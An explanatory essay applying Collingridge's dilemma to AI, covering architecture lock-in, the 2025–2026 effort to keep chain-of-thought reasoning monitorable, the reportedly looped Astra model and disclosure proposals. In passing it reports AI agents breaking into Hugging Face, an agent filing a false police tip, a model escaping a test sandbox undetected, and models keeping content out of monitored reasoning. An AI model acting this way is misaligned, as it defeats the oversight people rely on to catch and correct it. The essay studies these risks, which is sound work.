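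In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is neural networks. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but they became practical on a large scale only when people began running them on GPUs, chips developed for video games. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the same argument to the transformer, whose large, regular calculations fit GPUs unusually well. Models that trained efficiently attracted better tools and more investment, which made it easier to train more of them. This is Arthur's mechanism, but it doesn't show that another architecture would have been better.

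Hooker used the hardware lottery to explain how deep learning came to dominate. Since then, chipmakers have begun to design for the models, so chips and models now influence each other. The lottery has little bearing on the choice between written and latent reasoning, because a Coconut-style model performs the same kinds of multiplication as an ordinary transformer and runs on the same chips. But its disadvantage in pre-training comes partly from the hardware, since GPUs work best on a whole text at once and the model has to take its hidden steps in order.

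### Software

Software used to be a strong reason to stay with established chips. Most AI researchers write programs with a library such as PyTorch, which contains hundreds of basic operations, and each operation needs its own code for each kind of chip. A chipmaker's engineers had to write all of this code before researchers could comfortably use the chip.

*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, which makes its own chip, used AI to do much of this work. A language model received the documentation for one operation and wrote the code. One program checked the code for cheating, such as calling an existing version of the operation. Other programs compiled the code, ran it on the chip and compared the results with an ordinary processor's. Any errors went back to the model, which had three attempts of up to fifteen tries each.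 Over several large runs, the system produced working code for 481 of 568 operations, about 85 per cent. One pass through the set took a few hours.

That greatly reduces the cost of leaving an established chip but doesn't eliminate it. Hammond and colleagues aimed for correct code, not fast code, and a company training a frontier model needs both. They also left out some operations beforehand, including those that use complex numbers, which the chip does not support.

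AI agents can now rewrite much larger programs. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Old programs used to be a standard example of entrenchment, because companies would keep them for decades to avoid rewriting them.

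In both cases the agents had a known correct result to match. The new version of Bun had to behave like the old one, and Meta's operations had to produce the same results as another processor. No such reference exists for an untried AI design, so agents can make the design cheaper to build without making it easier to tell whether it is safe.

### Training methods and the transformer's rivals

A few dozen laboratories decide how to train large models, and they can change their methods from one model to the next, often within months. But trying an unproven architecture is expensive, because a laboratory that uses one for a leading model may end up with nothing to sell.

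Laboratories have nevertheless been replacing large parts of the transformer. Its attention layers compare each token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. State-space layers keep a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation but can lose details. Hybrid models use both. IBM's Granite 4.0, from October 2025, includes models with nine state-space layers for every attention layer, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, from December 2025, use a similar mixture. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaces attention in three out of four layers with another method that needs less computation. These are working products from large companies, a stage most rivals to the transformer never reached, but they all still use some attention.

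The Chinese company MiniMax built its M1 model as a hybrid in mid-2025 but returned to full attention for M2 a few months later. Its engineers explained that the layers requiring less computation had shown weaknesses in complex reasoning at larger scale, and that the software supporting them was less mature. The second reason fits Arthur's model, since full attention had better tools because more people had used it. The first is an ordinary technical defect, so lock-in does not explain the whole decision.

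Diffusion models, a different kind of rival, start with a scrambled or blank passage and fill it in over several passes, working on many words at once instead of writing one token after another. Their main attraction is speed. Mercury, a family of diffusion models sold by the start-up Inception, can produce more than a thousand tokens a second. Google showed an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, but it scored well below one of the company's small conventional models on a test of difficult science questions. Most of these systems still use the transformer architecture to fill in the text.

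The transformer is therefore entrenched but not fully locked in. Developers can replace most of its attention layers while keeping their chips, training data and customers. An approach to AI that did not depend on training huge networks on huge amounts of text would have to do without most of those advantages.

### Skills, products and rules

Skills take years to change, as universities revise their courses and researchers move between fields. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that a dominant design such as the transformer influences industry standards, teaching and research priorities, and that practitioners and policymakers become biased towards methods that need a lot of computing. A student who has only trained transformers is unlikely to propose a different design.

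AI agents could weaken this effect by supplying skills that a researcher lacks, but they could also strengthen it. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that AI makes existing research frameworks more productive, so scientists give up more by leaving them. The paper is about science in general, but its argument fits AI research well because agents have far more examples of transformer code to learn from than of code for any other architecture.

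Products are easier to change, at least for the company that runs the model. Most customers send text and get text back, so a provider can change the architecture behind the service and switch everyone over almost at once. Customers may not notice, which makes the change easy to reverse but also easy to make without public discussion. Openly released models are harder to change. *Why do we need social singularity?* contrasts models like Meta's Llama, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download, with systems customers can reach only through the developer's service. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can offer a safer version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

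Legislators and regulators control the rules, and they usually need years to change them. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a doctoral thesis on the control of AI, describes how societies build policies and institutions around a widely used technology that then help legitimize it. The European Union's AI Act shows how a rule can fit one paradigm better than another. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That made sense when a model's abilities came mainly from the computing power used in training, but the threshold doesn't measure abilities that a model gains by reasoning for longer in use, whether in words or in hidden states. The European Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, which makes this part of the Act easier to correct than most legislation.

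### Does fast development make AI easier to steer?

If AI agents can rewrite a large program in days, a company that regrets a design should be able to abandon it sooner than companies in earlier industries could. A car maker that wanted to change a design in 1980 had to refit its factories, and millions of its old cars were still on the road. An AI company that regretted adopting latent reasoning could train its next model to reason in words and then move its customers to that model. On this view, AI is easier to change than almost any technology Collingridge studied, so there is less need to act before the evidence is available.

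The same speed leaves outsiders little time to act. Hao and colleagues published Coconut in December 2024, and the press report that OpenAI's Astra might contain a latent loop came 21 months later. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. At that pace, a legislature that started work on latent reasoning when Coconut appeared would finish in 2028, by which time developers might have gone through several generations of models.

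Easier rewriting also removes only some of the obstacles to reversing a technology choice. In Arthur's model, buyers stay with the leading technology because it has become more valuable, even though switching costs them nothing. If latent reasoning gave a company's models a real advantage, the company would lose customers by abandoning it while competitors kept it, even if an agent could help engineers restore the old design in a week. The advantage could also grow if every laboratory used its agents mainly to improve latent models. For the next few years, the developers who had made such a choice would be best placed to reverse it, but each would have a commercial reason to wait for the others to go first.

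## What happened to the effort to keep AI reasoning readable?

Between July 2025 and December 2026, AI developers faced something close to a real test of the dilemma. Safety researchers warned them about latent reasoning while it existed only in small experimental models and any company could have declined it and lost little. By the end of 2026, leading models still wrote out much of their reasoning, but monitors could learn less from it, and OpenAI had reportedly adopted a limited form of a technique the researchers had warned about. Companies were testing and publishing more than before, but none had made a binding commitment to hold back. Ordinary improvements in the models also seem to have caused much of the decline in what monitors could learn, which refusing a new architecture would not have prevented.

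### The warning and the year that followed

In their July 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues warned that models need written reasoning only on hard tasks. On easier ones they merely tend to write it, and further training could remove the tendency. The researchers also listed four developments that could make monitoring less useful:

- Much more training by reward, which might let the text drift away from ordinary English.
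- Training that grades the reasoning itself.
- Indirect pressure, for example when training a model to give attractive answers also changes how it reasons.
- New architectures that can reason at length without text.

The paper recommended that developers create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier saved version if monitorability fell during training. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Fourteen months later, they were arguing in public about whether OpenAI had ignored the paper.

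Latent reasoning was unimpressive at the time. *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, an article in Quanta Magazine, gives results for the two designs that Korbak and colleagues cited, Coconut and the looped model by Geiping and colleagues. On a test that involved choosing among many options, Coconut scored 97 per cent and written reasoning scored 77.5, but on elementary maths Coconut scored 34 per cent and written reasoning 43. The looped model, from Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, had 3.5 billion parameters and scored about 28 per cent on elementary maths. That easily beat an older model twice its size, but the leading models of 2025 solved nearly all such problems. Shibo Hao, who led the work on Coconut, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were unlikely to adopt latent reasoning soon because they would have to re-engineer so much.

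On January 27, 2026, the companies' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommended that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until other ways of inspecting a model give similar insight. This went further than the 2025 paper, which had only asked developers to consider the matter. But companies adopt new architectures because they perform better, so all else is rarely equal. The Forum did expect developers to give up some performance, since its example was a developer rejecting a change that made a model slightly more capable but much less legible. It did not say how much performance was worth giving up, and it added that other considerations might override its recommendations.

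OpenAI published a reassuring result in March 2026. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) examined whether models could shape their reasoning on request, since a model that could do this might also be able to keep incriminating material out of it. The researchers tested 13 models on a set of more than 13,000 tasks, each of which paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. The best model followed the instructions 15.4 per cent of the time and the worst 0.1 per cent. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. In one small open model, it also fell more than tenfold during training by reward.

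OpenAI's researchers said they did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. They described the test as an early warning and promised to report the scores in future system cards. In April the company acted on another request from the 2025 paper by releasing most of the data sets it used to measure monitorability (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced those tests, reported that the leading models of the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that a monitor that read the reasoning caught more than one that saw only actions.

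The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was gloomier about the future. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts from companies, government and elsewhere, and concluded that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. By the summer of 2026, forecasts were mostly pessimistic even though the published measurements were mostly good.

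### Astra and recurrent depth

The press report about OpenAI's Astra appeared in The Information, a news outlet, on September 1, 2026, and described a technique called recurrent depth. Its source was one anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

Recurrent depth is another name for the looped transformer, and Goldstein's model shows how such a loop works. It has two layers at the start, a block of four layers that can repeat, and two layers at the end. If the block runs r times, the computation passes through

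2 + 4r + 2 layers.

Running the repeating block once gives the model 8 layers of computation, and running it 25 times gives 104, but the model still stores only eight layers' worth of learned numbers. The technique appeals to companies because they can get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model. The computation inside the repeating block stays in numbers that people cannot read. But the model still writes a token at the end of each full pass, so it keeps a chain of thought.

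Greenblatt wrote that, if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected his remarks and many others in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Greenblatt thought the amount of looping was probably limited, but he was more afraid that OpenAI would keep increasing it until the model did nearly all its reasoning out of sight. He knew from recent experience how useful readable reasoning was. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the outside investigators, including Greenblatt, had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

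Kokotajlo first reacted with an expletive. He had helped write *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which a leading company adopts neuralese in March 2027, and the real report came six months before that date.

About four hours after the story appeared, Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a 2023 model that could do little in a single pass. He wanted to keep confused reporting from starting a race among competitors to abandon readable reasoning because they believed OpenAI already had. Some of the alarm then subsided. Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low, but still found the direction worrying and urged him to set up an industry-wide standard.

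Some researchers had thought the panic excessive from the start. One, quoted by Mowshowitz, compared modest looping to adding a few more layers, which developers had done for years without anyone calling it neuralese. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research was worried about what OpenAI could do next. A company with a working looped model can loop it much more without inventing anything new, although very deep loops are hard to train.

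OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, acknowledges that monitorability fell. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This triggered the early warning that OpenAI had set up in March, less than six months after it was put in place. The card also contains better news. Astra did not seem able to hide reasoning that it needed to write down to complete a task, and a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions still worked reliably, according to Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper, who had since joined OpenAI.

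OpenAI has not confirmed the use of recurrent depth in the same way. Pachocki did not deny it in his reply, and when Hashim asked for details, the company referred him back to that reply. Mowshowitz writes as if the matter were settled, but draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 5, 2026) still says only that Astra is "reportedly" a looped transformer. The figure for depth comes from Pachocki, and outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing the architecture.

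### How much of the decline is due to architecture?

OpenAI attributed the fall to Astra being much more intelligent than earlier models. Korbak said the company had found no sign that architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought had caused it. A more capable model can do more reasoning without writing it out, just as a good mathematician writes fewer lines of working than a student.

Mowshowitz accepted that capability explained much of the decline but doubted that it explained all of it. The decline was larger than earlier trends suggested, and he knew of nobody who had predicted it. OpenAI's March study had also found that training by reward reduced a model's control over its reasoning, but Astra's control grew during such training. He suspected another cause, perhaps the looping itself or a change in the training methods.

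The best public measurement of unwritten reasoning comes from the UK institute, which gives models maths problems without letting them write out their working. It measures a problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need to solve it. Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes, according to Ifeng Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. An earlier estimate for the system card was about 30 minutes, and the institute warned then that this might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training.

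If the figures are roughly right, unwritten ability grew more than sixfold while depth, by Pachocki's account, remained no more than twice that of a 2023 model. Greater depth alone therefore probably does not explain the growth, unless a little extra depth has a disproportionate effect. That is possible, since some problems become solvable only once a model can fit in a few more steps.

Experiments on smaller looped models are also evidence against blaming the architecture alone. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) compared looped models with ordinary models of similar size or depth on eight tasks and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. When the researchers deliberately stressed the monitoring, however, more looping reduced monitorability on some of the logic, science and engineering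 tasks. These results fit the view that a small amount of looping does limited harm, but they are less reassuring about a large amount.

OpenAI published its own investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, on November 10. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined four possible causes: pre-training, architecture, training by reward, and training on text that other models had written. They looked at how each affected two stand-ins for monitorability, which were what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control the chain it writes.

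Better pre-training and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Training by reward and training on model-written data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Pachocki is one of the paper's senior authors, so his company now agreed that architecture can contribute, after saying it was not to blame for Astra.

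The post by draganover collects further evidence on pre-training. Models with better perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, are consistently better at reasoning without writing. Companies have always tried to improve perplexity, so if this pattern holds, one of the most basic goals of language modelling has worked against readable reasoning since long before anyone proposed a loop.

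The UK institute's tests of several companies' models support the same conclusion. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Ifeng Tech reports that Google DeepMind has also said its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. Companies keep their architectures private, so outsiders can't rule out that several changed their designs at once, but a shared practice would more easily explain a decline at more than one company.

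The institute also tested monitors that see only actions, which would matter more if written reasoning became useless. Researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and Anthropic had supplied a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Even so, action monitoring, the obvious substitute for readable reasoning, seems to be becoming less reliable at the same time.

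If OpenAI's account is right, steering developers away from one feature would have done little to protect readability. Monitorability would have fallen by nearly as much even if every company had promised in July 2025 never to use latent reasoning or loops. To prevent that, developers would have had to slow the improvement of their models or find a way to train readability back in. Either would have demanded much more of them than leaving out an experimental feature.

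Architecture still deserves attention because a heavily looped or fully latent model might not need to write out any of its reasoning. An ordinary transformer gradually gets better at reasoning without text, but it still needs text for a long enough problem.

The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes that developers train models directly to have informative chains of thought. Its researchers restored much of the monitorability of models in which it had been damaged in several ways, and they also improved undamaged models. This seems to conflict with the usual advice not to train the reasoning, which developers follow because they fear teaching models to write reasoning that passes the monitor. The researchers set out to avoid that effect, but a company would want strong evidence that they had succeeded before relying on the method in a model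 as capable as Astra.

### Proposals for disclosure and accountability

In much of the argument over Astra, experts were guessing about facts that OpenAI already knew. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had by then joined the company, called this "frankly insane" in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Ball compared it to people arguing online about a public company's finances instead of relying on audited accounts, and he wanted legislation to create similar audits for AI.

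The disclosure proposal that Redwood Research published on September 10 is more detailed. A company would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Outside evaluators would verify the reports without having to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to tell them if the company was misreporting.

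Redwood also asked companies to share evidence of how architecture and training affect monitorability, and to let third parties review it regularly, perhaps every six months. Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considered risky, what evidence would persuade it that one was safe, and how it would weigh performance against monitorability.

The inclusion of prototypes is the part of the scheme most relevant to Collingridge's problem. Redwood points out that a company can abandon a design more cheaply early in its research than after building a product on it. Outsiders who learned of a design only at release would usually be too late to influence it.

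A report on depth alone would not show the decline that comes from scaling. Redwood's partial answer is to compare how much a new method raises a model's abilities without a chain of thought with how much it raises its abilities overall. If abilities without a chain of thought rose unusually fast by historical standards, the method would probably be encouraging latent reasoning. If both rose in the usual proportion, ordinary progress would be the likelier cause. These figures could have settled much of the dispute about Astra.

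In the European Union, some of this information already goes to a regulator. The 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice turns that request into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Officials can question a company about its filing, but the filing does not limit what the company may build, and researchers outside the AI Office may never see it.

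The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a stronger demand in *Suspicious Minds* (Lawfare, November 18). They argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it, because AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack and a false tip that an Anthropic agent submitted to a police department. After such an incident, investigators need to know whether an agent made a mistake or pursued a plan, and a record of its actions may fit either.

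This argument applies regardless of what made a model unreadable, so it avoids the dispute about loops. But if better text prediction itself makes models less readable, such a broad rule against trading scrutability for capability could hold back nearly every new model. Legislators would then have to decide how much loss of scrutability to tolerate.

### Which half of the dilemma failed?

Researchers foresaw the danger better than Collingridge would have led anyone to expect. They identified it when the technology was young, and cited the paper on which, according to The Information, OpenAI's technique was partly based. But they had no idea how quickly monitorability would fall, or how much safety would be lost as it did. Part of Collingridge's information problem therefore remained, because a company deciding whether to accept a small loss of readability for a better model needs to know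 those things too. In March 2026 the best available test suggested that there was little to worry about yet.

The power problem, as Collingridge described it, had not yet arisen. In July 2025 no products, suppliers or customers depended on latent reasoning, and a company's managers could have ruled it out. But nobody had both the authority and the motive to rule it out for the whole industry. Governments had no rule on the subject and did not know what the companies were building. The companies knew, but each had to consider what its competitors might do. Competition, one of Collingridge's sources of inflexibility, was limiting the companies' choices before anything depended on the technology.

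Pachocki seems to see the problem similarly. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay he published five days after the Astra report, he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He called for widely mandated safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, as a condition of further development. OpenAI had said in Astra's system card that it would not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned. It did not state the limit, so other companies could not match it and outsiders could not tell when OpenAI had reached it.

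The warning may have had some effect. OpenAI built and released tests, published unflattering results, and kept Astra's depth fairly low. Mowshowitz, no admirer of the company, believes it uses far less looping than it could, partly to protect the chain of thought. Nobody can say how deep Astra would have been without the 2025 paper.

The paper's decision to request so little can also be defended. A binding promise to avoid all recurrence would have forbidden a modest loop that, if OpenAI is right, did little harm, and it would not have addressed the larger decline from scaling. A limit on depth would have been a better rule, but in July 2025 nobody knew how to measure depth consistently across companies, which researchers can now do. Mowshowitz doubts that companies will keep depth low without an agreement if greater depth proves useful. They could still make an agreement now without giving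 up much, since none is known to have built a leading model that depends on deep loops.

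## What did Collingridge recommend, and does it suit AI?

Collingridge recommended that people stop relying on forecasts and prefer decisions whose mistakes they can find and correct easily. For AI, this supports keeping systems' reasoning readable, mainly because this helps people notice when something has gone wrong. It also supports continuing to develop more than one AI paradigm, at least in research. The advice is less useful where a single mistake could be impossible to correct, and it leaves open who should have the power to demand a correction.

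### Decisions that people can correct

Suppose a city can connect a new suburb by bus or by tram. If few people ride the buses, the city can move them to other routes within months, but a little-used tram line would leave it with tracks it cannot move and a loan to repay. The bus decision is corrigible in Collingridge's sense because the city can discover that it was wrong and correct it cheaply. AI researchers use "corrigible" differently, to describe an AI system that accepts correction by people.

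The control cost is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken, such as printing new timetables or tearing up the tracks. It leaves out the harm people suffer in the meantime. A rough sum for the whole loss is

loss = h × (t₁ + t₂) + C,

where h is the harm per year, t₁ is the number of years before anyone discovers the mistake, t₂ is the number of years it takes to fix, and C is the control cost. If empty buses waste £1 million a year, and the city takes a year to notice, half a year to act and £100,000 to change the route, the mistake costs £1.6 million. If an empty tram wastes £8 million a year, and the city takes a year to notice, four years to close the line and £30 million to remove it, the mistake costs £70 million.

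A choice is insensitive to error when being wrong would, in Collingridge's words, "make little difference to the final pay-off" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). A flexible choice leaves other options open afterwards. The city can move its buses to another route, but it can't do that with a tram line. Many small units usually leave more options open than a few large ones, though they may cost more to run. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, so that a wrong decision loses less money.

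Controllability is broader than corrigibility. It depends on how effectively, cheaply and quickly the wider society can change a technology's direction. A bus company might fix every bad route promptly while residents who would rather have cycle paths can't get anyone to consider them. The company's decisions are corrigible, but the residents have no control over the city's transport. Similarly, if Astra does use recurrent depth, OpenAI could remove it from the next model, but nobody outside OpenAI could make it do so.

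### The hedging circle

In the hedging circle, electricity planners build capacity to meet demand that the new capacity helps create. Better forecasting would not break the circle, because the circle starts from the planners' view of which mistake would be worse.

Suppose that in ten years a country will need either 10 or 14 large power stations. Each unnecessary station wastes 1 unit of money, and each missing station costs 5 units in blackouts and lost production. Building 14 when only 10 are needed loses 4 units, while building 10 when 14 are needed loses 20. Cautious planners therefore build 14. The electricity company then has spare power to sell, so it cuts prices, and customers install electric heating. Demand rises until all 14 stations are needed, so the forecast of 14 looks correct, and the planners start their next forecast from the higher demand.

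The planners' reasoning is sound for the two options they compared, but they could also have built 10 large stations and added small plants only if demand grew. Suppose small plants cost 50% more than large ones for the same output, but can be finished before a shortage begins. The worst result is an extra cost of 4 × 0.5 = 2 units, which is better than the possible loss of 4 from building everything at once. This holds as long as small plants cost less than twice as much as large ones for the same output. Planners caught in the circle have little chance to discover that this option is better, because they never see what demand would have been without the extra stations.

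Generous forecasts do not always come true, however. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* cites an official forecast that the United States would have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The country had 98. When demand falls short, the remaining customers may have to pay for the oversized system, and their higher bills can drive more of them away. RMI, an American energy research organisation, calls this the "utility death spiral" and reports that planners increasingly guard against it by investing in batteries, energy efficiency and other small projects, much as Collingridge would have advised.

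Forecasts of AI demand partly fit the same pattern. A company with too little computing power may lose customers to a competitor, so having too much can look like the smaller mistake. A company with spare capacity can use it by cutting prices, offering free products or letting its models reason for longer. Use then rises, the company can cite the increase when it plans its next data centre, and relying on methods that need less computing starts to look risky.

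But investors in AI bear much of the cost of a mistake themselves, so they have a reason to question the forecast. The old electricity monopolies could usually pass that cost on to their customers. Chips also become outdated much sooner than power stations do. And people may use more AI because it is useful. But if customers wouldn't pay what the computing costs, rising use is weak evidence that anyone needs the next data centre.

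Collingridge's trap fits best where forecasts of AI demand feed into forecasts of electricity demand. Infrastructure News' *Just how expensive could it be if we get electricity demand wrong*, an article about planning power for data centres, describes the same two errors. Forecasting too much demand burdens ratepayers, while forecasting too little risks blackouts. A utility that fears blackouts may build for every data centre that developers propose, and the plentiful power may then attract more data centres. The power stations will last for decades, and households that never use AI may help pay for them.

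### Experts and large projects

Collingridge did not expect experts to break the circle. He thought they depended on the organisations that paid them and tended to be too optimistic and too technical. According to Genus and Stirling, he gave three reasons why experts' biases go unnoticed. Richer interests can hire more experts, a few people can dominate a field, and official secrecy can protect important facts from criticism. His example of domination was Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings produced a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

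Collingridge did not want to replace such people with neutral experts. He expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists arguing for a policy, as long as others could criticise them. OpenAI's secrecy about Astra's architecture made such criticism harder.

Collingridge's suspicion also applies to safety researchers. Some have spent years on methods for monitoring chains of thought and may overrate how much safety depends on those methods. Advocates of readable reasoning could publish what evidence would change their minds, as Redwood Research has asked companies to do for risky architectures.

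Collingridge objected to large, capital-intensive units partly because engineers learn most of their lessons from them after the money has been spent. If engineers build a hundred small plants instead, they can apply what they learn from the first few to the rest. Collingridge and Margetts studied the computerisation of Britain's social security system and argued that large government computing projects can also meet his criteria for an inflexible technology. AI agents may make code easy to rewrite, but an AI system would still be hard to change if thousands of offices had reorganised their work around it.

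### Popper, Lindblom and small steps

Collingridge took his preference for correctable decisions from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can never prove a general theory true but can look for facts that would refute it. In his 1979 doctoral thesis, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making*, Collingridge applied this idea to values, arguing that value judgements often have factual consequences. If a council builds a tram to help poor residents get to work and few of them ride it, that counts against the council's judgement. On this view, a decision is rational if people have exposed it to serious criticism, even if nobody has shown it to be the best available. Because any decision may be wrong, Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to reverse.

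Collingridge was arguing against "justificationism", the idea that a decision is rational only if the people making it can justify it. David Sanford Horner, who applied Collingridge's argument to computing, says they usually can't, because they would need more information than they can get, and what they have is about the past rather than the future they are choosing. They also have to defend each value by appealing to another, which needs its own defence. Horner borrows a more modest standard from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people's duty is to do what they think right in the situation as they understand it. They should then keep testing their values against the facts.

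Collingridge's approach drew its practical side from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in a 1959 essay on "muddling through" for small changes to existing policy instead of grand plans. People with opposing interests adjust to one another along the way and catch mistakes that a central planner would miss. Collingridge went further and wrote that society should avoid any decision it cannot take in small steps. He also wanted the interest groups involved to share power, each with a veto.

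That would be hard to arrange for AI. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how weaker groups could gain real influence. An irrigation scheme has identifiable neighbours, but AI may affect nearly everyone, and giving every group a veto would stop most decisions.

Scholars have since lost interest in Lindblom's approach. *Incrementalism*, a review of its influence, calls it a spent intellectual force and quotes Collingridge, writing with Edward Woodhouse in 1993, on its failure to produce a lively research tradition. This doesn't show that the approach is wrong, but it does mean that later researchers did little to refine the advice.

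### The criteria applied to two AI choices

The table applies Collingridge's criteria to the choice between readable and latent reasoning, and to the choice between one dominant AI paradigm and several live ones. Each cell begins with the option that the criterion favours.

| Criterion | Readable or latent reasoning | One paradigm or several |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes quickly | Readable. Monitors can catch some misbehaviour in the text, though less than in 2025. | Unclear. Comparing paradigms can expose a flaw that all models of one kind share, but safety researchers have more designs to study. |
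| Low control cost | Similar at first. Giving up latent reasoning becomes costly if competitors keep it. | Several. Developers can switch to something that already works. |
| Flexibility | Readable. Developers can probably add latent reasoning later more easily than they can give it up. | Several, if someone keeps paying for the weaker ones. |
| Insensitivity to error | Unknown. Nobody can yet say how much harm unreadable reasoning would hide. | Several for ordinary faults, but one for a disaster that any single system could cause. |
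| Controllability | Readable, if companies let outsiders see the reasoning. | Several, if customers and regulators can really choose between them. |
| Small scale and low fixed costs | Latent, if it gives the same performance from a smaller model. | One. Each extra paradigm needs its own research and training runs. |

The case for readable reasoning is mostly that it shortens t₁, the time it takes to discover a mistake. AI agents can make it faster and cheaper for a developer to replace a design, but nobody will replace it until they know something is wrong. The advantage of readable reasoning shrinks as ordinary models become harder to monitor.

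The criteria conflict over scale. A looped model can get more performance from fewer learned numbers, so it better fits Collingridge's dislike of large, expensive units. But companies would probably spend the savings on stronger models and keep their data centres just as large, so finding mistakes quickly seems the more important criterion.

Corrigibility and controllability also conflict when a developer decides whether to release a model's weights. Published weights can't be recalled if the model proves faulty, so keeping them private makes correction easier. But outsiders can study and adapt published weights without depending on the company, so someone who cared most about wider control might publish them anyway.

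A less obvious drawback of diversity is that each added option can be another source of disaster. The economist John Kay argues that because nobody can forecast energy prices or technologies, energy policy should develop as many uncorrelated options as possible. If a country has four independent energy sources, each able to meet its needs alone and each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. But if four AI paradigms are in wide use, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that affects everyone, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Collingridge distrusted probabilities of this kind, but adding options reduces the first risk and increases the second whatever figure replaces the 10 per cent.

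Funding a rival paradigm only at a modest scale would avoid exposing everyone to its failures. But switching to it later would still be risky, because small models may not show how it would behave at full size.

### Errors too large to learn from

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the good safety records of aviation and civilian nuclear power partly to learning from lesser failures. People could still learn even from the Chernobyl accident, which killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may cause some 4,000 early deaths from cancer. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, people might not be able to use what they learned.

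Collingridge's best reply is that his rule already excludes such gambles. If no remedy exists, the decision isn't corrigible, and he would advise against it. Developers could still experiment where failures are survivable, for example in an isolated test environment or a small release. They can then learn from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, as the aviation industry learns from minor failures, especially if investigators can read the agents' reasoning.

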